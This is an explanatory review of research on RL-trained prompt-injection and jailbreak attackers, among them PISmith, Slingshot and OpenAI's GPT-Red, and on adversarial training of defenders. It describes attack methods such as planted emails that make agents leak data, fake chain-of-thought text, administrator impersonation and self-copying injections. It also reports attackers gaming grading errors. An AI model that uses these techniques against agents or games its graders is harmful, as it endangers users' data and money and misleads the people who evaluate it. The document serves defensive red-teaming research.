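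They trained the attacker on 100 examples from one collection of questions and tested it on 13 collections, with Meta-SecAlign-8B as the target. A judge model decided whether each attack succeeded. The figures are averages over the 13 collections.

| Attacker | Success with one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 4% to 7% | – |
| Three search methods | 11% to 21% | – |
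| Plain GRPO | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith without the entropy reward | 9% | – |
| PISmith without extra weight for successes | 57% | – |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

The entropy reward made the larger difference. Giving successes extra weight helps little if the attacker has already stopped finding them. Training on 300 examples from three collections raised single-attempt success further, to 99%.

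Search looks much weaker here than in Nasr and colleagues' tests, where it beat a larger Meta-SecAlign model 96% of the time. The tests and search programs were different, so any comparison of RL and search depends heavily on how well each method is implemented and how long it runs. RL-Hammer's results also varied between tests. It succeeded 98% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-8B on InjecAgent, close to PISmith's 99%, but fell far behind PISmith on the harder question collections.

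PISmith's attacks on AgentDojo agents succeeded with one attempt 62% of the time against GPT-4o Mini and 24% against GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model. Allowing ten attempts raised the GPT-5 Nano figure only to 38%. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance, at least one in ten would succeed 94% of the time. So either some cases are much harder than others, or the attacker keeps repeating ideas that don't work. More varied training data helped more than extra attempts, raising single-attempt success to 52%.

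Yin and colleagues also tested seven other defences and found none that both resisted PISmith and left the model fully useful. Those that blocked more attacks also blocked more harmless material.

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramer, 2026) takes another approach to training an attacker when successes are rare. A jailbreak only has to make the target comply, but a prompt injection usually has to produce one particular action with the right details, and random attempts almost never do. The paper's attacker, AutoInject, therefore learns from a reward based on comparing attacks, so one failed attack can still score better than another. It succeeded 22% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, where templates failed completely. It was also competitive with RL-Hammer while using fewer queries and less access to the target's environment, so it better indicates what an outsider could do.

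### Partial credit and checks by program

Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) took RLbreaker's design, in which a small policy picks how to rewrite a prompt, and changed its parts one at a time. Their paper, *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, appeared at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. They compared dense rewards, which give partial credit, with sparse rewards, which give credit only for complete success. They conclude in the conference abstract that dense rewards and longer episodes, meaning more rewriting steps before the attacker starts again, are the main causes of success.

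The detailed results are more mixed. Against two small Llama models, attackers trained with the dense reward succeeded on 37% and 35% of requests, compared with 32% and 31% for those trained with the sparse one. But the sparse reward gave better results against Qwen3 4B (63% to 46%) and Tiny Aya (59% to 49%). When the researchers added filters that screened prompts and replies, the dense reward gave better results in every combination.

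The paper's explanation is that partial credit helps most when full success is rare. The dense reward measured how similar the target's reply was to a reference answer, so it could distinguish between failed attacks on a strong defence. When the defence is weak, the attacker can learn from real successes, and rewarding similarity may mislead it.

Longer episodes helped the policy against the Llama models, hurt it against Qwen and made almost no difference against Tiny Aya. The policy did worse with ten ways to rewrite a prompt than with five, probably because it had more to explore with the same amount of training. Training on 20 harmful questions worked better than training on 5 or 520.

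All four target models were small, with only 1 to 4 billion parameters. The paper also counts an attack as successful if the reply is similar enough to the reference answer and contains no refusal words. This test is close to what the attacker trained on, and a similar reply isn't necessarily harmful. The results are better evidence about what makes this kind of RL learn than about how dangerous it is.

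Attacks on agents can be checked more reliably, because a program can detect whether the agent took a forbidden action. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) uses this kind of check to train an attacker called Slingshot. Slingshot has no tools of its own, but it talks to an agent that has tools and belongs to another person or company. For example, it might pretend to arrange a meeting while trying to get the agent to reveal its owner's passport number. The program counts the attack as successful only if the agent makes the required tool calls with the right details or reveals the information.

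Slingshot's reward gives most credit for confirmed success. A judge model adds partial credit for a coherent strategy, while refusals, gibberish and conversations that the agent ends all reduce the total. Like RL-Hammer, Slingshot trains against an easy and a hard target, but both of Slingshot's targets are the same model, and the hard one has instructions to watch for security threats.

On the most difficult tasks, which Slingshot hadn't seen in training, it succeeded 67.0% of the time against a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 1.7% for the baseline. On tasks that the attackers eventually solved, the expected number of attempts fell from 52.3 to 1.3. Without the judge's partial credit in training, the success rate was 58.5%, so the program's yes-or-no check accounted for most of the improvement. The judge's scores were used in training but not in calculating the final success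 rates.

Slingshot also worked on models it hadn't trained against, with success rates of 56.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39.2% on Meta-SecAlign-8B. Training took 156 hours on a single A100, a data-centre chip that was already several years old, or the equivalent. That is little computing for an attacker that needs hardly any attempts once trained. Nellessen and Kachman had allowed for long conversations, but these weren't important, at least in this setting, because the attacker mostly learned to send short, direct instructions instead of gradually persuading the agent.

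### Developers test their own models

Google DeepMind was already running adaptive attacks on its own models before *The Attacker Moves Second* appeared, and several researchers worked on both. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes a set of automated attacks that runs continuously against old, current and planned versions of Gemini. In the main scenario, an attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions to forward private information. The attacker doesn't know what that information is, so the researchers optimize each attack on invented secrets and conversations, then test it on new ones.

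Many defences that did well on fixed tests failed after small changes to the attacks. More capable models weren't always safer, and some were easier to attack because they followed instructions better. Training Gemini on attacks made it more resistant without noticeably harming its other abilities, which contradicts a common view that adversarial training always makes a model less useful.

Shi and colleagues don't expect training alone to solve the problem, because nobody can list every possible attack. They recommend protection at several levels, including the application around the model, to make attacks harder and more expensive. That is a more modest standard than the one Nasr and colleagues apply, and the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show the difference. Google had used what it learned from these attacks to strengthen Gemini 2.5, yet the search later succeeded against the Pro model without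 an added defence in every AgentDojo case. However, the search could tailor each attack to one case, whereas Shi and colleagues were most concerned about a single attack that works on many users. They also note that the deployed product has safeguards beyond the model itself.

Outsiders can also test deployed models, though usually with fewer resources. In June 2026, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, on 7,826 harmful requests. Franco (2026) reports the results in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, later updated to include Fable 5.1. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

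| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which develops several promising prompts at once | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated refinement of one prompt | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The refinement figures cover only some of the requests. In nearly 47,000 attempts on each of the two models, fixed disguises almost never worked. Adaptive search did much better, and most of its successes came within the first one or two steps.

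Much of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 under tree search came from replying less often. Across the tree search and persuasion tests, Fable 5 replied to 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus. Not replying is still a safeguard, so the 5.0% figure is the better measure of how much harmful help got through. But the test contained only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often legitimate users would also get no reply.

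These rates are far below those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but the attackers were much weaker. They were open-weight models following prompts, with small search budgets and no RL training against the targets. An attacker trained like RL-Hammer or PISmith might do considerably better.

Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models and the least resistant overall. Franco used a different attacker model against it, which could explain some of the difference but seems unlikely to explain all of it. Success with a single persuasive rewording rose from 0.4% on Fable 5 to 7.6% on Fable 5.1, but success on child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a stronger attacker alone wouldn't explain.

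## December 2025 to July 2026: OpenAI trains an attacker at production scale

RL-Hammer and Slingshot were small projects by the standards of a large AI company. A company that attacks its own products can use its most capable model as the attacker and give it information that outsiders never see. By December 2025, OpenAI was attacking the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, in this way.

The Atlas agent reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, so an instruction planted in an email could make it forward private documents or send money. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained with RL to write such instructions. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker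 uses this record to revise the draft, and can repeat the process several times. Outsiders get less information because OpenAI doesn't show users its models' full reasoning.

OpenAI chose RL partly because an attacker may have to steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps before it is clear whether the attack worked. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. The attacker also found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

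OpenAI then trained the agent on attacks that still worked and gave all Atlas users the new version. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. Fortune (2025) quoted Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who hoped this approach would let the company "stay ahead of our adversaries". But OpenAI thinks prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

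BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. The article also quotes Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security firm Wiz, who considers RL a useful way to keep adapting to attackers but not enough on its own.

### From one product to many

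OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026. The company trained it from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, using about as much computing power as the RL stage of a recent production model. OpenAI calls this the largest documented safety training run. The training also included some ordinary tasks so that the attacker would remain good at following instructions and reporting honestly.

An attacker on this scale needs a huge number of situations to practise in, so OpenAI converted tasks it already used to train its models in useful skills. An agent might be searching the web, reading email, calling a customer's software or fixing code. The training program interrupts it and lets GPT-Red change one thing the agent is about to read, such as a web page, the body of an email or a few unimportant files. GPT-Red can't change the user's instructions or the way the agent's tools work. In some tasks, it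 has to put its attack in an image that it makes with an image generator.

Other tasks cover direct injection. The system prompt sets a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and GPT-Red tries to get the target to break it by writing a lower-priority message. A program can usually check whether the target broke the rule.

There are also some jailbreak tasks, in which a judge model scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. OpenAI rejects jailbreaks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for, for example, a translation, because the user would learn nothing new from the reply. It also rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

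### One round of training

GPT-Red and its defenders train at the same time. Suppose a baker has asked an agent to list the flour prices in this week's emails from suppliers. A round of training would then go as follows:

1. The training program picks the task, the files that go with it and one defender from the available models.
2. It picks a place for the attack and a goal. Here, GPT-Red may rewrite one supplier's email, and its goal is to make the agent send the bakery's customer list to a stranger. GPT-Red sees the baker's request and the original email.
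3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one final version. The program discards the trial runs.
4. Programs and judge models check that the attack follows the rules, for instance on format or length. An attack that breaks them earns a reward of 0.
5. The program puts the finished email into the baker's task, and the defender carries on from there.
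6. The program scores both sides. GPT-Red needs the agent to send the customer list. The defender needs to ignore the planted instruction and produce the list of prices.
7. RL updates both models.

Steps 4 and 6 address problems from earlier work. An attacker that could edit anything might earn its reward by faking parts of the task that a real attacker doesn't control, which is a form of reward hacking.

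The scoring also avoids the weakness that Paulus and colleagues identified in zero-sum rewards. If each side earns 1 for reaching its own goal and 0 otherwise, both get 0 when the agent gets confused and abandons the price list without sending anything. This means GPT-Red isn't rewarded for causing confusion, nor the defender for giving up. OpenAI often uses symmetrical rewards for direct injection, where following the rule is the whole task.

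Step 3 gives GPT-Red much of its power. OpenAI had an untrained attacker make a series of attempts, each informed by the last, and compared these with the same number of independent attempts. The informed attempts succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. GPT-Red can also write short programs that test many variations at once.

This access is only partly realistic. OpenAI limits the number of queries and says it designed the setup around a realistic attacker. But GPT-Red sometimes gets the defender's full record of actions and the probability the defender gave to each token, while an outsider attacking a closed model usually gets neither.

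### Why one defender wasn't enough

In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often fell into mode collapse, repeating one narrow class of attacks. This is a little surprising, because in Self-RedTeam an adapting defender had been enough to keep the attacks varied. OpenAI's attacker did change tactics over time, and its success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist one tactic, then recovered as the attacker found another. But it could still be using only one tactic at a time, because repeating whatever currently works best against a single defender earns the most reward.

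That calculation changes when the attacker faces several defenders with different weaknesses. Suppose there are three defenders and three tactics, and each tactic works 90% of the time on one defender and 10% of the time on the other two. An attacker that always uses the same tactic succeeds 37% of the time on average, compared with 90% for one that first works out which defender it is facing and then picks the right tactic. Training now rewards the attacker for knowing all three tactics and for using its trial runs to choose between them.

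OpenAI trained an attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights, then tested the attacks that worked on each defender against the other eight. These attacks didn't always work on the other defenders, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to the target.

Training against more than one target doesn't always have this effect. RL-Hammer trained on two models at once but still converged on a single template, probably because its reward favoured attacks that beat both. GPT-Red faces one defender per round and can study it first. But if all the defenders shared a weakness, GPT-Red would have little incentive to find others. OpenAI therefore used defenders that were highly resistant to different kinds of attack.

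Training the defenders alongside the attacker seems to help too. Attackers that OpenAI trained against a fixed defender became very good at beating it, but they did worse against other defenders and were more prone to mode collapse. With self-play, later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, old or new, so they weren't just adapting to the latest defender.

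### GPT-Red against people and untrained models

The most widely reported result compares GPT-Red with human red-teamers. OpenAI recreated scenarios from a late-2025 public competition in which people planted instructions for AI agents to find. It removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. OpenAI reports that, against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red had trained on different scenarios and goals.

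Part of this gap comes from practice, because GPT-Red could try attacks on the target before submitting one. OpenAI ran the same test with GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started from. Without practice, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average. With practice, it did much better than people, but GPT-Red still beat it at the same number of practice queries, so training helped too.

The human figure also seems to be an average, since OpenAI's paper describes the comparison in terms of average success rates. An average is a poor measure of what the best people can do, or what a crowd can do together. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the crowd as a whole did far better than its average submission.

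OpenAI adds that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people overall, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, made the narrower claim that, compared with a person, it is "very, very good at finding exactly what will work" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

A second comparison with GPT-5.5 shows more clearly what training added. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 both attacked a command-line coding agent, trying to make it leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. They used the same software, could carry lessons from one scenario to the next, and ran three times each. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. The test was small, and the agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

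The vending-machine test was the most realistic. Andon Labs had installed a machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that chats with customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red got a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. In the price attack, it made its message look as if it came from a trusted administrator. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and was testing new safeguards with the machine when it announced GPT-Red.

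This is only one system, but it is a useful example because the attack was developed on a copy. Someone with a good enough copy of a product could do most of the work of developing an attack without sending any suspicious messages to the real one.

An early version of GPT-Red also found a new class of attack, which OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought. The attacker plants text that imitates the target's private reasoning, and the target treats the text as its own. According to OpenAI, these attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. Outside researchers independently found the same weakness at about the same time, so others would have known about it even if OpenAI had kept it private.

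### What GPT-5.6 learned to resist

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, the model family released in July 2026. GPT-5.6's RL included a collection of these attacks alongside many other tasks. GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in GPT-Red's own training.

The results range from almost perfect to mediocre, depending on the test. The table shows them all as failure rates, so lower is better. Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models.

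| Test | Source of the attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection in new settings | GPT-Red, attacking GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% |
| Indirect injection in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red, attacking GPT-5.6 | Under 4% |
| Indirect injection, attacks and subjects held back from training | Strong attacks saved from earlier, and tasks of unfamiliar kinds | 11% to just under 50% |
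| Indirect injection, the competition's original attacks | People, in late 2025 | 0% |
| Search and function calling | Strengthened versions of known attacks | 9% for Sol |

The 0.05% is a share of attempts, and GPT-Red makes many attempts. In August, OpenAI updated its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) to define the rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the defender, so 0.05% means one success in 2,000 queries. If every query had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 queries and about a 39% chance in 1,000. Under the same assumption, a 4% rate on the indirect test would give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one success in 25 attempts.

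Real attempts aren't independent, as PISmith's results against GPT-5 Nano showed, so these are only rough guides. GPT-Red also learns from its failures, which improves its later attempts.

GPT-Red's 84% success rate on GPT-5.1 can't be compared directly with its rate of under 4% on GPT-5.6, because the first is described as a share of scenarios and the second is an average over attempts. The drop is probably still large, since OpenAI found that the average rate fell steadily from GPT-5.3 onwards.

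Indirect injection is probably harder to resist than direct injection because the agent has to use the material that contains the attack, whereas a model protecting a PIN can follow a simple rule.

GPT-5.6's failure rates of 11% to just under 50% come from deliberately difficult tests. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one collection of tasks from each subject, along with the whole subject of agentic coding. A test that uses attacks with a good record will produce more failures than one that counts every draft GPT-Red tries.

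Some of the failures may come from mistakes in the tests. OpenAI says that ambiguous tasks and grading errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible. Its attackers had learned to exploit such errors in direct injection. For instance, when one system prompt banned symbols and pictograms, the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation. OpenAI later improved the grading to make this harder.

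A model can also resist attacks by doing less of what users ask. To check for this, OpenAI tested general ability and over-refusal, and it reports that the extra training didn't harm GPT-5.6's normal abilities. This is consistent with Google DeepMind's experience with Gemini, and one would expect it when the reward requires the defender to finish its task.

### A defender that knows its attacker

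GPT-5.6 trained on many of GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could therefore adapt to GPT-5.6 only during the tests, by experimenting on it and adjusting each attack.

Ma and colleagues found that a defender trained against one fixed attacker can still lose to another. A low success rate for GPT-Red is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red and similar attackers, but weaker evidence that it resists attackers that work differently.

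The tests that don't depend on GPT-Red's attacks only partly fill this gap. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the competition, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. But those attacks were fixed and were written months before GPT-5.6 came out, so they are a weaker test than an attacker who adapts. The results on agentic coding are better evidence, because some of the resistance carried over to that work even though it was left out of this part of GPT-5.6's training.

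A stricter test would be to retrain GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6, or to give the same computing power to a team that had no part in building either model. Either would give a better estimate of what a determined, well-funded attacker could achieve.

### Where the training was thin

GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and attacks that use images. OpenAI plans to do more on all three.

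In the system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resists jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 does. The test uses difficult attacks that adapt over several turns, so it covers two of the areas in which GPT-Red had less practice. It leaves out the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public product. OpenAI regards the results as a rough indication because it is still changing the test, but they suggest that the large gains against prompt injection didn't spread much to other attacks.

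Separately, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many different harmful requests. That is about 4,500 times the computing used to train Slingshot. Few attackers could match it, though they don't need to search for everything that OpenAI searched for.

GPT-Red also controls only one message or a small set of files in each attack. Its training did not cover attackers who can plant several pieces of text in different places, each harmless alone.

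### Does safety now improve itself?

OpenAI's announcement, *Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness*, describes GPT-Red as the start of a flywheel in which better models make better attackers, which help train more resistant models. The next attacker then trains against those harder targets.

Parts of this claim have good evidence. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and became a much stronger attacker. In a small controlled experiment, OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could practise on the defender, and a model that trained alongside the defender. The attacker that trained alongside the defender produced the most resistant defenders and improved them fastest. This experiment is the best support for the claim because only the attacker differed.

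The improvement from one GPT release to the next is harder to interpret because OpenAI changes many things between releases. On a test of attacks hidden in connected services such as email, GPT-5.1 scored 65%, GPT-5.2 scored 97% and later models scored nearly 100%, according to the system card. OpenAI says in its paper that early versions of GPT-Red contributed to training from GPT-5.2 onwards, but says in its announcement that this began with GPT-5.3. If the announcement is right, the largest gain on this test came before GPT-Red contributed to training.

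Nobody has yet shown that a more resistant model makes the next attacker better, though OpenAI expects it to. One reason for doubt is that successful attacks may become too rare for the attacker to learn from. Suppose that only one in 2,000 of its final attempts succeeded. If it trained with GRPO in groups of 64, about 97% of groups would contain no success, and it would learn nothing from them with a simple yes-or-no reward. MART stopped after four rounds for much the same reason. GPT-Red has some ways around this problem. It can practise many times before each final attempt, it sometimes gets feedback on how close it came, and it can keep training against easier models. It is unclear whether these will be enough against GPT-5.6 and its successors.

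People still choose the tasks, decide what an attacker may change and define what counts as a failure. In an example from June 2026, GPT-Red found planted instructions that made an agent carry out a harmful task and also copy the instructions into its own emails or files, where another agent might read them. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI saw this only in simulations, and that its published examples show one agent making a copy rather than a chain of infected agents. People at OpenAI then made self-copying an explicit goal in GPT-Red's training, so that future models would learn to resist it.

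"Self-improvement" therefore reasonably describes one part of the process, in which models generate the attacks that train other models. The term doesn't mean that safety as a whole now improves without people, or that it improves in areas the tasks don't cover.

### Keeping the attacker private

OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and keeps it separate from the models it releases. OpenAI says this keeps the malicious skills it trained into GPT-Red away from people who would misuse them. Some press coverage was more dramatic, with Constantin (2026) writing in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that the company considers the model too dangerous to let anyone else near it.

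The case for secrecy is fairly strong. GPT-Red can break nearly all the models it trained against, including some that customers were still using, and its attacks worked on a live product made by another company. A developer can fix a model before release, but it can't make every business using an older model upgrade at once.

Secrecy also stops outside researchers from repeating OpenAI's tests or checking how varied GPT-Red's attacks are, and it keeps other companies from using GPT-Red to find weaknesses in their own models. Almost everything known about its performance comes from OpenAI.

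Secrecy doesn't prevent others from building a similar attacker. OpenAI has published the training loop, and PISmith and RL-Hammer show that much smaller teams can train effective attackers. Even GPT-5.5, without special training, did much better than the human average once it could practise on its target, although its safeguards might stop an ordinary customer from using it this way. The hardest things for outsiders to copy would be the large collection of realistic tasks, the range of strong defenders to practise on, and the computing power of a production training run.

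## Autumn 2026: What limits each side's training

If a target is so resistant that a new attacker never succeeds, RL has no successes to reinforce, so the target may look safe from trained attackers. In autumn 2026, researchers found a way around that protection. Others found that an attacker with thousands of successes can still provide poor training material for a defender.

### When every attack fails

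GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attack earns the same reward. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, a follow-up to PISmith, work out how often this happens. Suppose an attack earns 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, and that it works with probability s. The probability that a group of K attacks contains at least one success and at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

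The first subtracted term is the probability that all K attacks fail, and the second is the probability that they all succeed. With groups of eight, an attacker that succeeds 10% of the time can learn from about 57% of its groups. That share falls to 7.7% at a success rate of 1%, and to 0.8% at a success rate of 0.1%.

Larger groups don't solve the problem. When s is small, the formula gives roughly K × s, so a group of 80 attacks is about ten times as likely to contain a success as a group of eight, but it also takes ten times as many queries. At a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 queries per success regardless of group size. PISmith's remedies for rare successes don't help if every attack fails.

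The formula also applies to defenders, because swapping s and 1 − s doesn't change the result. Suppose a developer takes one attack, samples K replies from an agent and rewards the replies that resist. If the attack works with probability s, the agent resists with probability 1 − s, so the chance of getting both outcomes in one group is the same as before. An attack is most useful for training when it works about half the time. The agent can learn from 57% of groups when the attack works 10% of the time, but from hardly any when it works once in 1,000 attempts. The agent can also learn from hardly any groups when the attack works 999 times in 1,000, because it almost never produces a good reply to reinforce.

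A developer can't judge from an attacker's overall success rate whether its attacks are useful in this way. If half of them always work and the other half never do, the attacker succeeds 50% of the time, but the agent learns nothing from any of them. In practice, an agent's reward usually also depends on finishing the user's task, so its replies can earn different rewards even when they all resist the attack.

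Both sides stop learning from each other when the defender wins nearly every time. The defender no longer needs to improve against those attacks, but it may still have weaknesses that the attacker never found.

### Easier targets first

Yin and colleagues ran into this problem with Luna and Terra, the two less capable models in the GPT-5.6 family. They used PISmith to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the attacker. The attacker could query the target and see whether each attack worked, but couldn't see the target's weights or probabilities. Training directly against either model had a 0% success rate. RL-Hammer, which trains on an easy target alongside the hard one, also scored 0%, because attacks that beat the easy target didn't work on GPT-5.6.

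Their solution was a curriculum in which the attacker trains against a series of increasingly resistant targets. The attacker must already beat each new target occasionally, so that some groups contain a success from the start. The training tasks and the RL algorithm stay the same throughout.

The tests came from AgentDyn, a collection of 560 cases in which an agent comes across a planted instruction while shopping, managing code on GitHub or doing everyday chores. The attacker trained only on the GitHub cases. The table gives the results for a single attacker, whose training ended with Terra.

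| Target | Did the attacker train on it? | Success with one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | No | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | No | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 71.4% | 95.4% |
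| Qwen3.6 27B with SecOPD | No | 49.0% | 87.1% |

SecOPD is a recent defence that trains a model to act as it would have without the planted text. Before RL, the small Qwen attacker almost never succeeded against the last six models. Its success rate within ten attempts was 0.2% on Muse Spark, a Meta model, and zero on the other five. The attacker also worked outside AgentDyn, succeeding against Terra within ten attempts in 29.9% of cases on AgentDojo.

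The attacker's results depended on the choice of first target and the steps that followed, not just on moving from weak targets to strong ones. When it started with one weak model, its later success rate against Luna within ten attempts was only 1.4%, compared with 87.5% when it started with a different weak model. Leaving out a step on the way to Terra cut the final success rate from 45.0% to 1.6%.

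A quick check before the last stage predicted the difference. The attacker that had skipped a step failed in all 1,800 trial attempts against Terra. The other attacker succeeded 1.9% of the time, or about 34 times, on only 11 of the 180 GitHub cases. Those few successes gave RL something to reinforce, and after training the attacker succeeded on many other cases. Yin and colleagues point out that the 1,800 failures show only that success was too rare to learn from on their budget, not that it was impossible.

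A 0% success rate for an attacker trained from scratch is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Both experiments used Terra, and in both the attacker began as the same small Qwen model and trained with the same algorithm, but the attacker's earlier practice differed.

A trained attacker can also be the starting point for training another. When Yin and colleagues trained their attacker further on Muse Spark 1.2, its success rate within ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta then released version 1.3, which it said was better at resisting prompt injection. With no further training, the same attacker still succeeded against the new version in 73.9% of cases. Making the target reason for longer didn't help much either. Attacks on Terra succeeded 48.4% of the time when it used little reasoning and 43.6% when it used a lot.

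### What this means for OpenAI's results

OpenAI had reported that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The 93.8% and 45.0% are compatible with this because they are for indirect injection against the two less capable models, and a case counts as broken if any of ten attempts works. OpenAI's own hardest tests of indirect injection had also produced much higher failure rates.

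Yin and colleagues tested their attacker on Sol but couldn't afford to train against it. The attacker succeeded in 2.9% of single attempts, close to the average of under 4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-Red's indirect attacks on GPT-5.6. The two tests used different tasks, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

The 2.9% probably understates what a trained attacker could do. On the GitHub cases, the attacker succeeded against Sol 7.9% of the time, about four times its success rate against Terra before it trained on Terra. An attacker that trained on Sol would therefore start with more successes to learn from. It might still improve less, since Sol is the most resistant model in the family. Yin and colleagues leave training an attacker on Sol to researchers with a larger budget.

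The curriculum could also keep OpenAI's flywheel working if successful attacks become too rare to learn from. OpenAI has many older models of varying resistance that it can use as intermediate steps. Outsiders can use many of the same models while the company sells access to them.

### More successful attacks, weaker defender

In the experiments that led to PIPETTE, He and colleagues found that adversarial training on more successful attacks often did not produce a better defence.

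The attack methods PISmith and RL-Hammer were tested against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. A separate copy of the model was then trained with RL on each method's successful attacks. Both copies were tested on 40 different tasks with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. One was a fixed template, and the other two were searches that kept revising their attacks. Each copy was scored on the attack that hijacked it most often. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection followed the attacker's instructions on 47.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

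He and colleagues repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning in place of RL, and with a Llama model in place of Qwen. The table also includes PIPETTE-Red, the attacker they later built.

| Model | Attacker | Practice tasks broken | Working attacks collected | Hijacked after RL, of 40 | Hijacked after supervised fine-tuning, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33% | 4,282 | 11 | 6 |
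| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 69% | 7,132 | 19 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 71% | 8,299 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 25% | 1,671 | 10 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 27% | 1,783 | 11 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE-Red | 41% | 2,112 | 4 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks produced a weaker defender than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large, at 19 tasks to 11. The others are one or two tasks. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the team picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages would therefore probably be lower on ordinary tasks. The experiment is evidence that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but it is weaker evidence that a bigger collection makes the defence worse.

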